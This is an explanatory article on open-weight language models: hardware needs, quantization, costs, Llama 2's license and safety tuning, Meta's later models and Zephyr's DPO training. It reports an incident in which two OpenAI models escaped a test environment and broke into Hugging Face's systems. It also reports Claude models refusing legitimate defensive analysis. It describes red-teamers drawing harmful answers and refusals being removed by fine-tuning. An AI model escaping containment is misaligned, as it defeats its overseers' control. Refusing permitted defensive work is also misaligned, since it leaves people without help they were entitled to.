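# Open-Weight Language Models on Consumer GPUs and the Debate over Access to Them

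## What open weights are and what it takes to run them at home

An open-weight language model is a text-generating program whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, anyone can download and run. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude instead keep the weights on their own servers, and users send in requests and receive answers. Meta, the owner of Facebook, brought open-weight models to a wide public with Llama 2 in July 2023, and companies in the United States, China and France have since released many others. The smaller ones run on a consumer GPU, a graphics card sold for home computers and mostly bought for games. Political scientists have used such models to sort speeches and to test how well machines persuade, and a Russian influence network has used them to write propaganda. Governments and companies disagree over whether developers should keep releasing them. Much of the disagreement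 arises because nobody can take back a released model and because running one costs little.

### What a release gives away

A language model writes by predicting the next piece of a text. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (an English token averages about three quarters of a word). It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through dozens of layers of multiplication and addition, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one of those tokens, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights, also called parameters, are the multipliers in those layers. They start random, and training gradually adjusts them until the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in its training texts.

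Releasing a model's weights matters more than releasing its code because training is the expensive part, and anyone with only the code would have to train the model from scratch. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a Brussels think tank, singles out weights among a model's components because whoever holds them can reuse or alter the model without repeating the training.

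Developers vary in how much they release besides the weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes a spectrum from closed models, which users reach only through the developer's website, app or programming interface (API), to open-source models, whose developers also disclose the training code and information about the training data. Models that are only open-weight fall in between, because their weights are public but their training code and data information are not. The older software meaning of "open source" also requires a license that lets people use the work for any purpose. Llama 2's license doesn't meet this requirement because it forbids certain uses. Open-source models are therefore a minority of open-weight models. Some sources use the term more loosely. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*,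 a ranking by a company that tests AI models, applies "open source" to any model with downloadable weights.

Control over a model depends on who holds its weights. The developer of a closed model sees every request and can log what users ask, close the accounts of those who break its rules, quickly add a filter or withdraw the model. Once someone has copied the weights to their own machine, the developer can do none of this, because requests don't pass through its servers, there is no account to close, and deleting the original file doesn't affect the copies. The developer still has the license, but Özcan and colleagues consider it a weak safeguard. They point to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the license prohibited military use. Training a model to refuse certain requests is also a weak safeguard, because users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning,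 a short round of further training.

Open-weight models do not always run locally, meaning on hardware the user controls. Many people use them through cloud companies, which can keep logs and ban customers much as a closed developer can. It takes both open weights and private hardware to keep a model's use hidden from everyone else.

The loss of control can also be useful, as Brookings illustrates with an incident from July 2026. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the intrusion with Claude models, the models refused much of the work because their guardrails treated studying an attack like carrying one out. The staff made more progress with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Having a model's weights lets defenders avoid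 a closed developer's restrictions, though it lets attackers do the same.

### How much memory a model needs

Open-weight models differ enormously in size. Among the ten text models that people downloaded most from Hugging Face in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others. Size decides who can run a model, because a graphics card works at full speed only on what fits into its own memory, and the arithmetic is short:

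memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 + working memory

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. At that precision, the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, takes up 14 gigabytes (GB), and the largest, with 70 billion, takes up 140 GB. At 4 bits per weight, they take up 3.5 GB and 35 GB. Consumer cards have between 8 and 32 GB of memory, so the small model fits on almost any of them at 4 bits, but the large one is slightly too big even for a 32 GB card.

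Running a model takes memory for the conversation as well as for the weights. For every token in the conversation, each layer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, so every token takes 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes, or about half a megabyte. A conversation that fills the model's 4,096-token window adds 2.1 GB.

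Later designs share these lists among parts of a layer, which saves a good deal of memory. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, needs about a tenth of a megabyte per token. But context windows have grown faster than the lists have shrunk. Several small models of 2026 accept 262,144 tokens, the length of a few novels. At a tenth of a megabyte per token, a full window would take about 26 GB in addition to the memory for the weights. Home users of such models mostly work with a fraction of the full window.

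### Quantization

Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, made home use practical by reducing weights from 16 bits to 4. The basic method is to round each weight to a coarse grid. For example, a simple scheme would store the weights 0.12, −0.53, 0.31 and 0.70 as whole numbers from −7 to 7, which fit within the sixteen values that four bits can distinguish.

The software finds the largest weight in the group, 0.70, and divides it by 7 to get a step size of 0.10. It divides every weight by that step, which gives 1.2, −5.3, 3.1 and 7.0, and rounds the results to 1, −5, 3 and 7. The file stores these whole numbers with the step size. When the model runs, the card multiplies each number by the step size and gets 0.10, −0.50, 0.30 and 0.70. The errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 and zero.

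A single outlier makes the rounding less accurate. If the group also contained a weight of 2.80, the step would grow to 0.40, and the first four weights would come back as 0, −0.40, 0.40 and 0.80. The software therefore works in small groups, often of 32 weights, each with its own step size, so that an outlier reduces accuracy only within its group. Storing one 16-bit step size for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so "4-bit" models of this kind really use 4.5 bits. Towards AI's *Open Models Find Their Role as Agent Token Bills Rise* lists the 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 12B, which has 11.95 billion parameters, at around 6.7 GB. That matches 4.5 bits per weight, whereas exactly 4 bits would come to 6.0 GB.

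In *AWQ* (2023), Ji Lin and colleagues measured how much rounding the weights degrades Llama 2. They used perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text it has not seen. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to a choice among five equally likely tokens, and lower is better. The model with 7 billion parameters scored 5.47 at 16 bits and 5.73 after plain rounding to 4 bits. Their own method, which first rescales the weights that matter most so that rounding hurts them less, scored 5.60 at 4 bits, about 2 percent worse than the 16-bit model. At 3 bits perplexity rose much further, to 6.24 with their method and 6.66 without it.

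Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored a perplexity of 4.97 at 4 bits, better than the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, while taking up less than half the memory (6.5 GB against 14 GB). Someone with a fixed amount of video memory therefore does better with a larger model rounded more coarsely, down to about 4 bits. However, perplexity is an average over ordinary prose, and a small average loss may hide a bigger one in long calculations, where one wrong token can spoil everything after it.

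Developers have since begun releasing quantized versions of their models themselves. The American company Thinking Machines published its Inkling model, which has about a trillion parameters, in both 16-bit and 4-bit versions, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. By the formula above, the 16-bit version needs about 2,000 GB and the 4-bit version about 500 GB, so even a roughly fourfold reduction leaves the largest models far too big for consumer GPUs.

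### Speed, and models that use only part of themselves

A model that fits into memory may still be slow. To produce one token, the card has to read every weight in use from its memory once and do about two arithmetic operations with each. Reading takes longer, so the processor is idle most of the time. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the fastest gaming card on sale, has 32 GB of memory and can read about 1,800 GB a second. A model with 27 billion parameters at 4.5 bits per weight takes up about 15 GB, so the card can produce at most 118 tokens a second. The card performs some 100 trillion operations a second and each token needs 54 billion, so the arithmetic alone would allow well over a thousand tokens a second.

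Quantization speeds a model up as well as shrinking it, because the card has less to read. Working on several texts at once also speeds it up, because the card can use each weight it has fetched for twenty conversations as easily as for one. This is how cloud companies get so much output from their machines.

Mixture-of-experts models address the same bottleneck in a different way. An ordinary, or dense, model uses every weight for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight at a time. Its name refers to its total of about 30 billion parameters (31 billion in Epoch AI's listing) and the roughly 3 billion that are active for any one token.

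The mixture-of-experts design makes a model faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the router may choose different experts for the next token and all of them have to stay loaded. At 4.5 bits per weight, the model takes up about 17 GB, like any other of its size. But the card reads less than 2 GB of that per token, which raises the maximum speed from about 100 tokens a second to more than 900. Other delays keep real speeds far below that limit. The design also helps people who have no large graphics card. A desktop computer's ordinary memory is perhaps twenty times slower than the RTX 5090's, so a dense model of this size runs painfully slowly, at around five tokens a second. With 3 billion active parameters, the same computer could reach up to about fifty tokens a second, which is faster than people read.

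### What a million words cost

The electricity to generate a million English words, or about four thousand short news articles, costs roughly 70 cents on an RTX 5090. This estimate assumes that the card runs a dense model of 27 billion parameters at 60 tokens a second, half the ceiling, and that electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A million words is about 1.33 million tokens, which take a little over six hours to generate. At its full rated draw of 575 watts, the card uses about 3.5 kilowatt-hours in that time.

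The same kind of model can also be rented. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists that Alibaba model, released in August 2026, at $3.00 per million output tokens, or $4 per million words. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest closed models, cost $50 per million output tokens at its launch, or about $67 per million words, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*.

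Electricity at home costs less than renting in both comparisons, but the main expense is the graphics card. TechSpot put a standard RTX 5090 at $5,090 in 2026. At a saving of $3.30 per million words against the rented Qwen model, the card pays for itself after about 1.5 billion words, or thirteen months of continuous writing. Working on many texts at once would make that time several times shorter. Still, somebody who only wants cheap text and does not already own a gaming computer will usually do better to rent. The reasons for running a model at home are privacy, a version that never changes, and not needing anyone's permission.

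The cost figures above, for both rented and local models, assume that reasoning is switched off. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the user pays for those tokens too. Artificial Analysis measured a wait of 119 seconds before Qwen3.8 27B began its answer, which at 64 tokens a second comes to more than 7,000 tokens of reasoning. With reasoning on, a million words of finished answers costs a multiple of the figures above.

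### What fits on a home card in late 2026

Many capable models fit on consumer GPUs. In early December 2026, two mixture-of-experts models tied for first place in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, the German edition of its ranking of small open-weight models. The table compares a selection of models from that ranking with the largest model in *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)*, the company's ranking of large open-weight models. The memory column assumes 4.5 bits per weight and excludes working memory. The score is the company's Progress Index, which combines many tests into one number.

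| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Memory (GB) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4 35B A3B | Alibaba | 35 | 3 | 20 | 300 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | 26 | 5.4 | 15 | 300 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | Nanbeige | 33 | 33 | 19 | 299 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | OpenBMB | 15 | 2.8 | 8 | 264 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | Institute of Foundation Models | 7 | 7 | 4 | 256 |
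| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 30.7 | 30.7 | 17 | 253 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2,800 | 104 | 1,575 | 341 |

The first three fit on a card with 24 GB of memory, and K2 Horizon 7B fits on one with 8 GB. K2 Horizon 7B also scores slightly above Gemma 4 31B, a model more than four times its size that Google released only in April. The company that publishes the scores re-estimates them as results come in (Nanbeige's model stood at 306 in November), so differences of a few points mean little.

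Estimates of how far such models trail the best closed ones have stayed fairly stable. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025), Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that a single top gaming card could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The strongest open-weight models of any size have trailed closed models by less, an average of four months since January 2026, as Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported in May. The need to fit on one card roughly accounts for the difference between the two lags.

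More recent scores point to the upper end of the range. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a home-sized model from February 2026, both score 144 on Epoch's index of general capability (Epoch AI, *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*). Epoch AI's history of the index shows that closed models passed that level between December 2024 and March 2025, so the lag was 11 to 14 months. The best score has since risen to 173. For the newest small models, only a rough estimate is possible. On the Progress Index, Qwen4 35B A3B scores 47 points above Gemma 4 31B, which is eight months older, and 41 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model. At that pace, it is about seven months behind Kimi. Adding Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap between the best open-weight and closed models puts the home user close to a year behind the best closed model.

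A year's lag is long at the present rate of progress, but the models already within reach perform well. Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, observed that this model came within a point of two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Such results probably overstate the abilities of small models somewhat. Epoch AI warns that their developers are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Small models can also store fewer facts. Towards AI found Gemma 4 12B weak on difficult questions that it had to answer from memory. It recommended the model for jobs such as extracting and tagging information in private documents, where the user's text contains the facts, as it does in much political text work.

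While the models improved, the hardware became more expensive. In August 2025 an RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500, according to Epoch. A year later the price had doubled to $5,090, as reported in TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). Khullar (2026), in *In a troubling sign, Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump*, reported increases of up to 30 percent in South Korea and attributed them to more expensive memory modules and higher charges from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Sellers asked up to $9,500 after the card disappeared from American online shops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. Prices of lower-end cards may rise too. TechRadar's *Nvidia GPU price hike rumor* reports talk of $2,000 for the mid-range RTX 5070 Ti, almost three times its list price. The shortage makes it more expensive for newcomers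 to start, but people can still use the cards they already own, and a model that needs 4 or 8 GB of memory runs on old ones.

At the other extreme, some open-weight models are too large to be useful at home. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026, as Willison noted, and its release set off a political dispute. Its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro, the last line of the table, is just as large. Even at exactly 4 bits per weight, it takes up 1,400 GB. That would fill 44 RTX 5090 cards, which would cost about $224,000 and draw some 25 kilowatts, not counting working memory or the computers to hold the cards. The mixture-of-experts design doesn't solve the problem, because the 104 billion active parameters alone take up 52 GB, more than any gaming card holds. Reading them from a fast solid-state drive at perhaps 10 GB a second would take about five seconds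 for each token. Anyone may download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only companies, universities, governments and those who rent machines from a cloud provider can run it at a useful speed.

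## Llama 2 and the terms on which Meta gave it away

The first LLaMA reached the public through a leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its four models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, only to researchers who applied for a copy. ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak* recounts that within days somebody had put the weights on the message board 4chan and on BitTorrent. BitTorrent users download files from one another rather than from a central server, so there was no single host that Meta could ask to take the weights down.

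On June 6, 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had weighed this risk. They conceded that open models let outsiders find and fix flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. But a developer can update a centralized model when people abuse it, they wrote, while criminals can keep using a leaked one indefinitely. As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, but LLaMA wrote it.

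The example doesn't prove much, since anyone can write such a note in a minute, and the same letter listed malware and phishing campaigns that people had made with ChatGPT. The senators had a stronger complaint about Meta's preparation. They found no sign in LLaMA's documentation that the company had thought about the ethics of a public release, and they asked whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. VentureBeat reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2, this time to everyone and for commercial use.

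### What Meta spent and what a user spends

Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes, each on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues explain in *Llama 2* (2023). Almost 90 percent of the text was English, and none of it came from Meta's own products. The company held back the 34-billion-parameter model because it had too little time to test it for dangerous behavior.

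| Parameters (billions) | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour | MMLU score | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 184,320 | $0.37 million | 45.3 | yes |
| 13 | 368,640 | $0.74 million | 54.8 | yes |
| 34 | 1,038,336 | $2.08 million | 62.6 | no |
| 70 | 1,720,320 | $3.44 million | 68.9 | yes |

The hours are for Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip with 80 GB of memory. A single A100 would have needed 21 years to train the smallest model and 196 to train the largest. Meta used its own machines, so the $2 is a rough assumption about what renting them would have cost. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 and GPT-4 scored 86.4. The largest Llama 2 roughly matched GPT-3.5 on this exam but was much weaker than both models at programming.

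Training all four models took 3.3 million GPU hours, which would have cost $6.6 million to rent, excluding salaries, failed experiments and the people who wrote and rated examples. Under the earlier assumptions about an RTX 5090's speed and power costs, the 7-billion-parameter model can write a million words for about 19 cents of electricity. Renting the GPUs to train that model would have cost $370,000, enough to buy the electricity for it to write about two trillion words, more than its training data contained. Touvron and colleagues counted it as a benefit of the release that other companies would not have to repeat the training, which they estimated had caused 539 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

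### How Meta taught the model to refuse

A base model only continues the text it is given. To turn Llama 2 into an assistant, called Llama 2-Chat, Meta first fine-tuned it on 27,540 requests paired with good answers. For most of the safety examples in this set, people wrote both a dangerous request and a suitable reply. Meta then relied mainly on comparisons, in which annotators wrote a request, saw two answers from the model and chose the better one. It gathered more than 1.4 million of these choices.

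It used them to train reward models, which give an answer a numerical score. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, σ gives 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, σ gives 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so training changes the weights much more. Meta built one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the most helpful answer to a question about bomb-making is not the safest. It then had the largest chat model write several answers to each request, kept the one with the highest score and fine-tuned models of every size on the answers it kept. In the last round it added reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model toward answers that score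 well.

The safety tuning addressed the senators' complaint almost point by point. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version made up a story about a robbery abroad, while the final version refused. More than 350 people, including specialists in election fraud and social media misinformation, tried to provoke bad answers. The average tester at first found 1.8 prompts an hour that drew such answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, and later found 0.45. The tuning also made the model sometimes refuse harmless requests containing a word like "bomb", and Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that it could go too far.

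For someone with the weights at home, though, 0.45 prompts an hour means one success in a little over two hours of trying, with nobody monitoring the attempts. Users could also avoid that effort entirely, because Meta released the base models alongside the chat models, and the base models had no safety training. Touvron and colleagues advised developers to add their own safeguards before using a base model, but a user who wanted none could leave them out.

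### The license

The license lets people use, alter and redistribute Llama 2 free of charge, under certain conditions. Under the best-known condition, any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, the month before the release, had to ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta could refuse at its discretion. Companies that passed the limit later were unaffected. Fortune (2023) read the clause as a move to lock out rivals and noted that it seemed inconsistent with the altruistic tone of the announcement.

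Another clause forbids using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model, except one derived from Llama 2. A developer could generate conversations with Llama 2 and fine-tune Llama 2 on them, but could not train a competing model on them. Meta was protecting its investment from distillation, which can transfer some of a model's abilities to another model at a fraction of the original cost.

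The license also requires users to obey the law and follow an acceptable use policy. Most of the policy's bans concern physical danger or crime, including weapons, military uses, illegal drugs and the operation of critical infrastructure. The part relevant to politics is a ban on intentionally deceiving people, which covers fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, impersonation without consent, fake reviews and other false engagement, and passing off the model's output as written by a human. The policy doesn't ban political persuasion. A party could use Llama 2 to draft leaflets that it publishes under its own name, but not to run social media accounts for a hundred invented voters.

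Meta can enforce the 700-million-user clause fairly well, because few companies are that large, their products are public and they have lawyers who read licenses. The ban on using Llama 2's output to improve other models is harder to enforce. A model trained on that output contains none of Meta's files, so to prove a breach Meta would need an admission, published training data or telltale phrases in the new model's answers. Smaller companies may still obey, since a breach could surface when an investor or buyer examines their business.

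The rules on deception have almost no force against someone running the model at home, whose requests Meta never sees. If Meta found a network of fake accounts and suspected Llama 2, the posts would not show which model had written them, and if the operators hid their identity, Meta would have nobody to sue. If Meta did identify them, it could end their right to use the model under the license, and they would then have to delete their copies, but Meta could not check that they had. Someone who got the weights from a third party may never have accepted the license, and it is doubtful whether copyright protects numbers produced by an automatic process. Meta could still close any of the accounts that were on Facebook, regardless of what had written the posts.

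Meta can enforce the clause that protects its commercial position more easily than the use policy, which is meant to protect the public. The policy does help honest companies know what to avoid, and it gives Meta grounds to act against a business that openly sells, say, fake reviews. But it does nothing to stop an influence operation that already depends on concealment.

### The quarrel over "open source"

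Meta called Llama 2 open source, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, objected. According to its *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, an open source license may not discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavor. The 700-million-user clause breaks the first rule, and the use policy breaks the second. The organization objected to Meta's use of the term but did not dispute its right to keep competitors out.

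It also objected to use restrictions because nobody can foresee what a technology will be good for, giving the example of Linux, the free operating system whose core now runs in medical devices, airplanes and rockets. Meta's policy rules out work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure, some of which could benefit society. Even the policy's requirement to obey the law causes problems where laws conflict or are unjust.

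Under this definition, no open-source license can forbid disinformation. Giving up such a ban loses little, because Meta can enforce so little of its policy. The policy is more likely to deter a water company that wants help with its maintenance manuals than a propagandist, who will ignore it. The stronger argument for Meta's side is that a written rule makes the company's position clear without burdening most users.

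Changing the license did not end the dispute over it. The Llama 3.1 license, in July 2024, let people train other models on Llama's output if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. The 700-million-user clause stayed and also appears in the Llama 3.2 license on Meta's site. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative accused Meta of "open washing" and complained that newer licenses shut out people in the European Union. That exclusion was narrower than the complaint suggests, because the Llama 4 clause quoted on the organization's forum applies to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

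### Why Meta released it, and what grew up around it

Touvron and colleagues argued that releasing the models would let many outside researchers and developers find faults that Meta had missed and make the models safer. Zuckerberg emphasized that it would promote innovation by letting more developers build with the technology. Meta also had a business reason. It made its money from advertising and did not sell access to its models, so giving one away cost it little revenue and undercut companies that charged for theirs. The senators had already noted that Meta's chief AI scientist called open models key to the company's commercial success. In 2026, Nolan judged in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the Llama family had given Meta influence over the field even as its rivals took more of the revenue.

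Much of that influence came through volunteers. In March 2023, shortly after the leak, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop by quantizing the weights to 4 bits. Contributors extended it to graphics cards and to other companies' models, and others built on it to make programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which spare the user most of the technical work. Hobbyists began posting quantized copies of new models soon after each release. By the time Meta published Llama 3 in April 2024, a newcomer could have it running at home within minutes. The model was just as available to propagandists, and a Russian network later put altered versions of it on its own servers.

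### Meta closes its best models and reopens some

In 2024 Zuckerberg expected Llama to become the industry's most advanced model the following year. But Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, and critics alleged that its training data had contained the answers to benchmark questions, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49 percent stake in the data company Scale AI, made its cofounder Alexandr Wang chief AI officer and reorganized its laboratories. That summer Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* contrasted this new tone with his earlier promises.

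The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 without downloadable weights, though Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported plans for an open version. Four months later Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on Muse Spark's output. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), quantization and other methods cut its memory needs from about 55 GB to under 20 GB, so it fits on one consumer GPU. It comes with a small drafter model that predicts the next several tokens. Glimmer checks these predictions together in one pass through its weights, which takes little longer than generating a single token.

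The terms were also new. Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, according to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026). This standard software license doesn't restrict who may use the model or for what purpose, so it meets the objections that the Open Source Initiative had raised to Llama 2's license.

Meta returned to restrictions with a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which it released on October 15. The model has 816 billion parameters and takes up about 459 GB even at 4.5 bits per weight. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that it can run at home on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. The page also lists llama.cpp among the programs that can run it. The license terms no longer depend on the number of users. Instead, a company needs a separate agreement if it sells access to the model and took in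 more than $20 million over twelve months, as Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Military and critical-infrastructure uses remain forbidden.

Meta promised in August to open this model, which was then its most advanced. Three days before the weights came out, the company launched the stronger Muse Wonder through its own API (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta intends to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. As of late 2026, Meta thus sells access to its best model and gives away the one before it.

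Zuckerberg's case for openness has changed too. In his August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that wide distribution is a safeguard because people with equally capable AI can check one another, whereas a single company or government with the only strong model could dominate everyone else. By that reasoning, keeping Muse Wonder's weights private needs a defense, but the essay offers only a promise of free or cheap access. He also asks Washington to protect distillation, which Llama 2's license had forbidden, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe."

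Meta was the main supplier of open-weight models in 2023, but by 2026 Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai had overtaken it. In the comparison Meta published alongside Muse Spark Open, Moonshot's Kimi K3 led a programming test with 85 points. Models from Z.ai and Alibaba also beat Meta's score of 76.4, though Meta's model came first in a test of choosing and using software tools. Zuckerberg attributes the Chinese lead partly to American restrictions on training data. Meta's missteps with Llama 4 and its year without an open release must have contributed too.

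Some of the Chinese companies also attached fewer conditions. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT license, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, and Alibaba released its Qwen3 models that April under Apache 2.0. Developers who found Meta's terms too restrictive could now choose a strong model with no use policy.

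## Zephyr and the cheap adaptation of an open model

Meta trained both its base model and the assistant made from it. In October 2023, a team of fourteen at Hugging Face made an assistant, Zephyr-7B, from an existing base model, Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral AI had released a month earlier under Apache 2.0. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reported that the assistant beat Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, a model ten times its size, on a test of conversation. Meta had gathered more than 1.4 million human choices between answers, while the Zephyr team gathered none and used larger models in place of human annotators.

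The Zephyr team relied on distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The developer needs the teacher's answers but not its weights, so a closed model can serve as the teacher through its API. Distillation takes far less computing than training from scratch, which is why Anthropic wanted the US government to act against its large-scale use by Chinese companies in 2026.

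### Learning from a larger model's examples and judgments

The team first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a public dataset of 1.47 million conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on the whole set produced a model that got capital letters wrong and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team then corrected the capitalization in the data, filtered out the unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 conversations.

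For the next step, the team needed comparisons between answers. Another public dataset, UltraFeedback, contained 64,000 requests, each with answers from four different models. GPT-4 had rated every answer for qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed the instructions. The team marked the answer with the best average as "chosen" and one of the other three as "rejected". They picked the rejected answer at random because always taking the worst one would have made the pairs less varied and too easy to tell apart.

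The last step, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on these pairs. For each pair, it reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen) ÷ p₀(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) ÷ p₀(rejected) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a whole answer, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy, made before this step began, assigns to the same answer. Each logarithm is zero if training has not changed the answer's probability and positive if training has made the answer more likely. The function σ is the one used in Llama 2's reward models. The constant β (beta) controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy.

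Suppose the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it 7.4 times as likely as before training, and the rejected answer has one of −3, which makes it a twentieth as likely. The difference is 5, and multiplying it by the team's beta of 0.1 gives 0.5. σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69, so the model has improved on this pair. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.97 and the next correction would be about 65 percent stronger than in the original case. With a beta of 1, the original log-ratios would give a loss of only 0.007, leaving almost nothing to correct. A low beta therefore lets the model move further from its starting point.

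DPO replaces two stages of Meta's procedure, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. In that procedure the developer looks for a model that earns high rewards without straying too far from the original. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known formula for the ideal solution:

p(answer) = p₀(answer) × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β × log(p ÷ p₀) + β × log Z. Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But Z is the same for two answers to the same request, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting these rewards into the loss that Meta used for its reward models gives the DPO loss. The developer can then train the assistant directly on a fixed file of pairs, without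 building a reward model or having the assistant write new answers during training.

A typical run took 2 to 4 hours on 16 A100 chips, or 32 to 64 GPU hours, which would cost $64 to $128 at $2 an hour. Even if each of the two training steps needed a separate run, the total would stay under $260, compared with about $370,000 to train the smallest Llama 2 from scratch. Zephyr's total excludes what Mistral paid for the base model and what other researchers paid OpenAI for the conversations and ratings, but anyone else who downloads those files avoids these costs too.

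Tunstall and colleagues also tested which steps mattered, using MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions on which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning on the conversations alone scored 6.64. One pass of DPO raised this to 7.00, and the final model, after three passes, reached 7.34. Fine-tuning on the best-rated answers instead of DPO lowered the score to 6.19, so the gain came from the comparisons, not simply from more good examples. DPO without the conversations scored only 4.76, because that model had not learned the dialogue format and kept printing the markers for new turns after its answer.

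### What the scores left out

AlpacaEval, the second test of conversation, measures how often GPT-4 picks a model's answer over that of an older OpenAI model. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam Meta had used to test Llama 2.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | MT-Bench (1–10) | AlpacaEval (% wins) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 | 7.34 | 90.6 | 61.4 |
| Mistral's own assistant | 7 | 6.84 | – | 55.4 |
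| Llama 2-Chat | 70 | 6.86 | 92.7 | 69.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | 7.94 | 89.4 | – |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8.99 | 95.3 | – |

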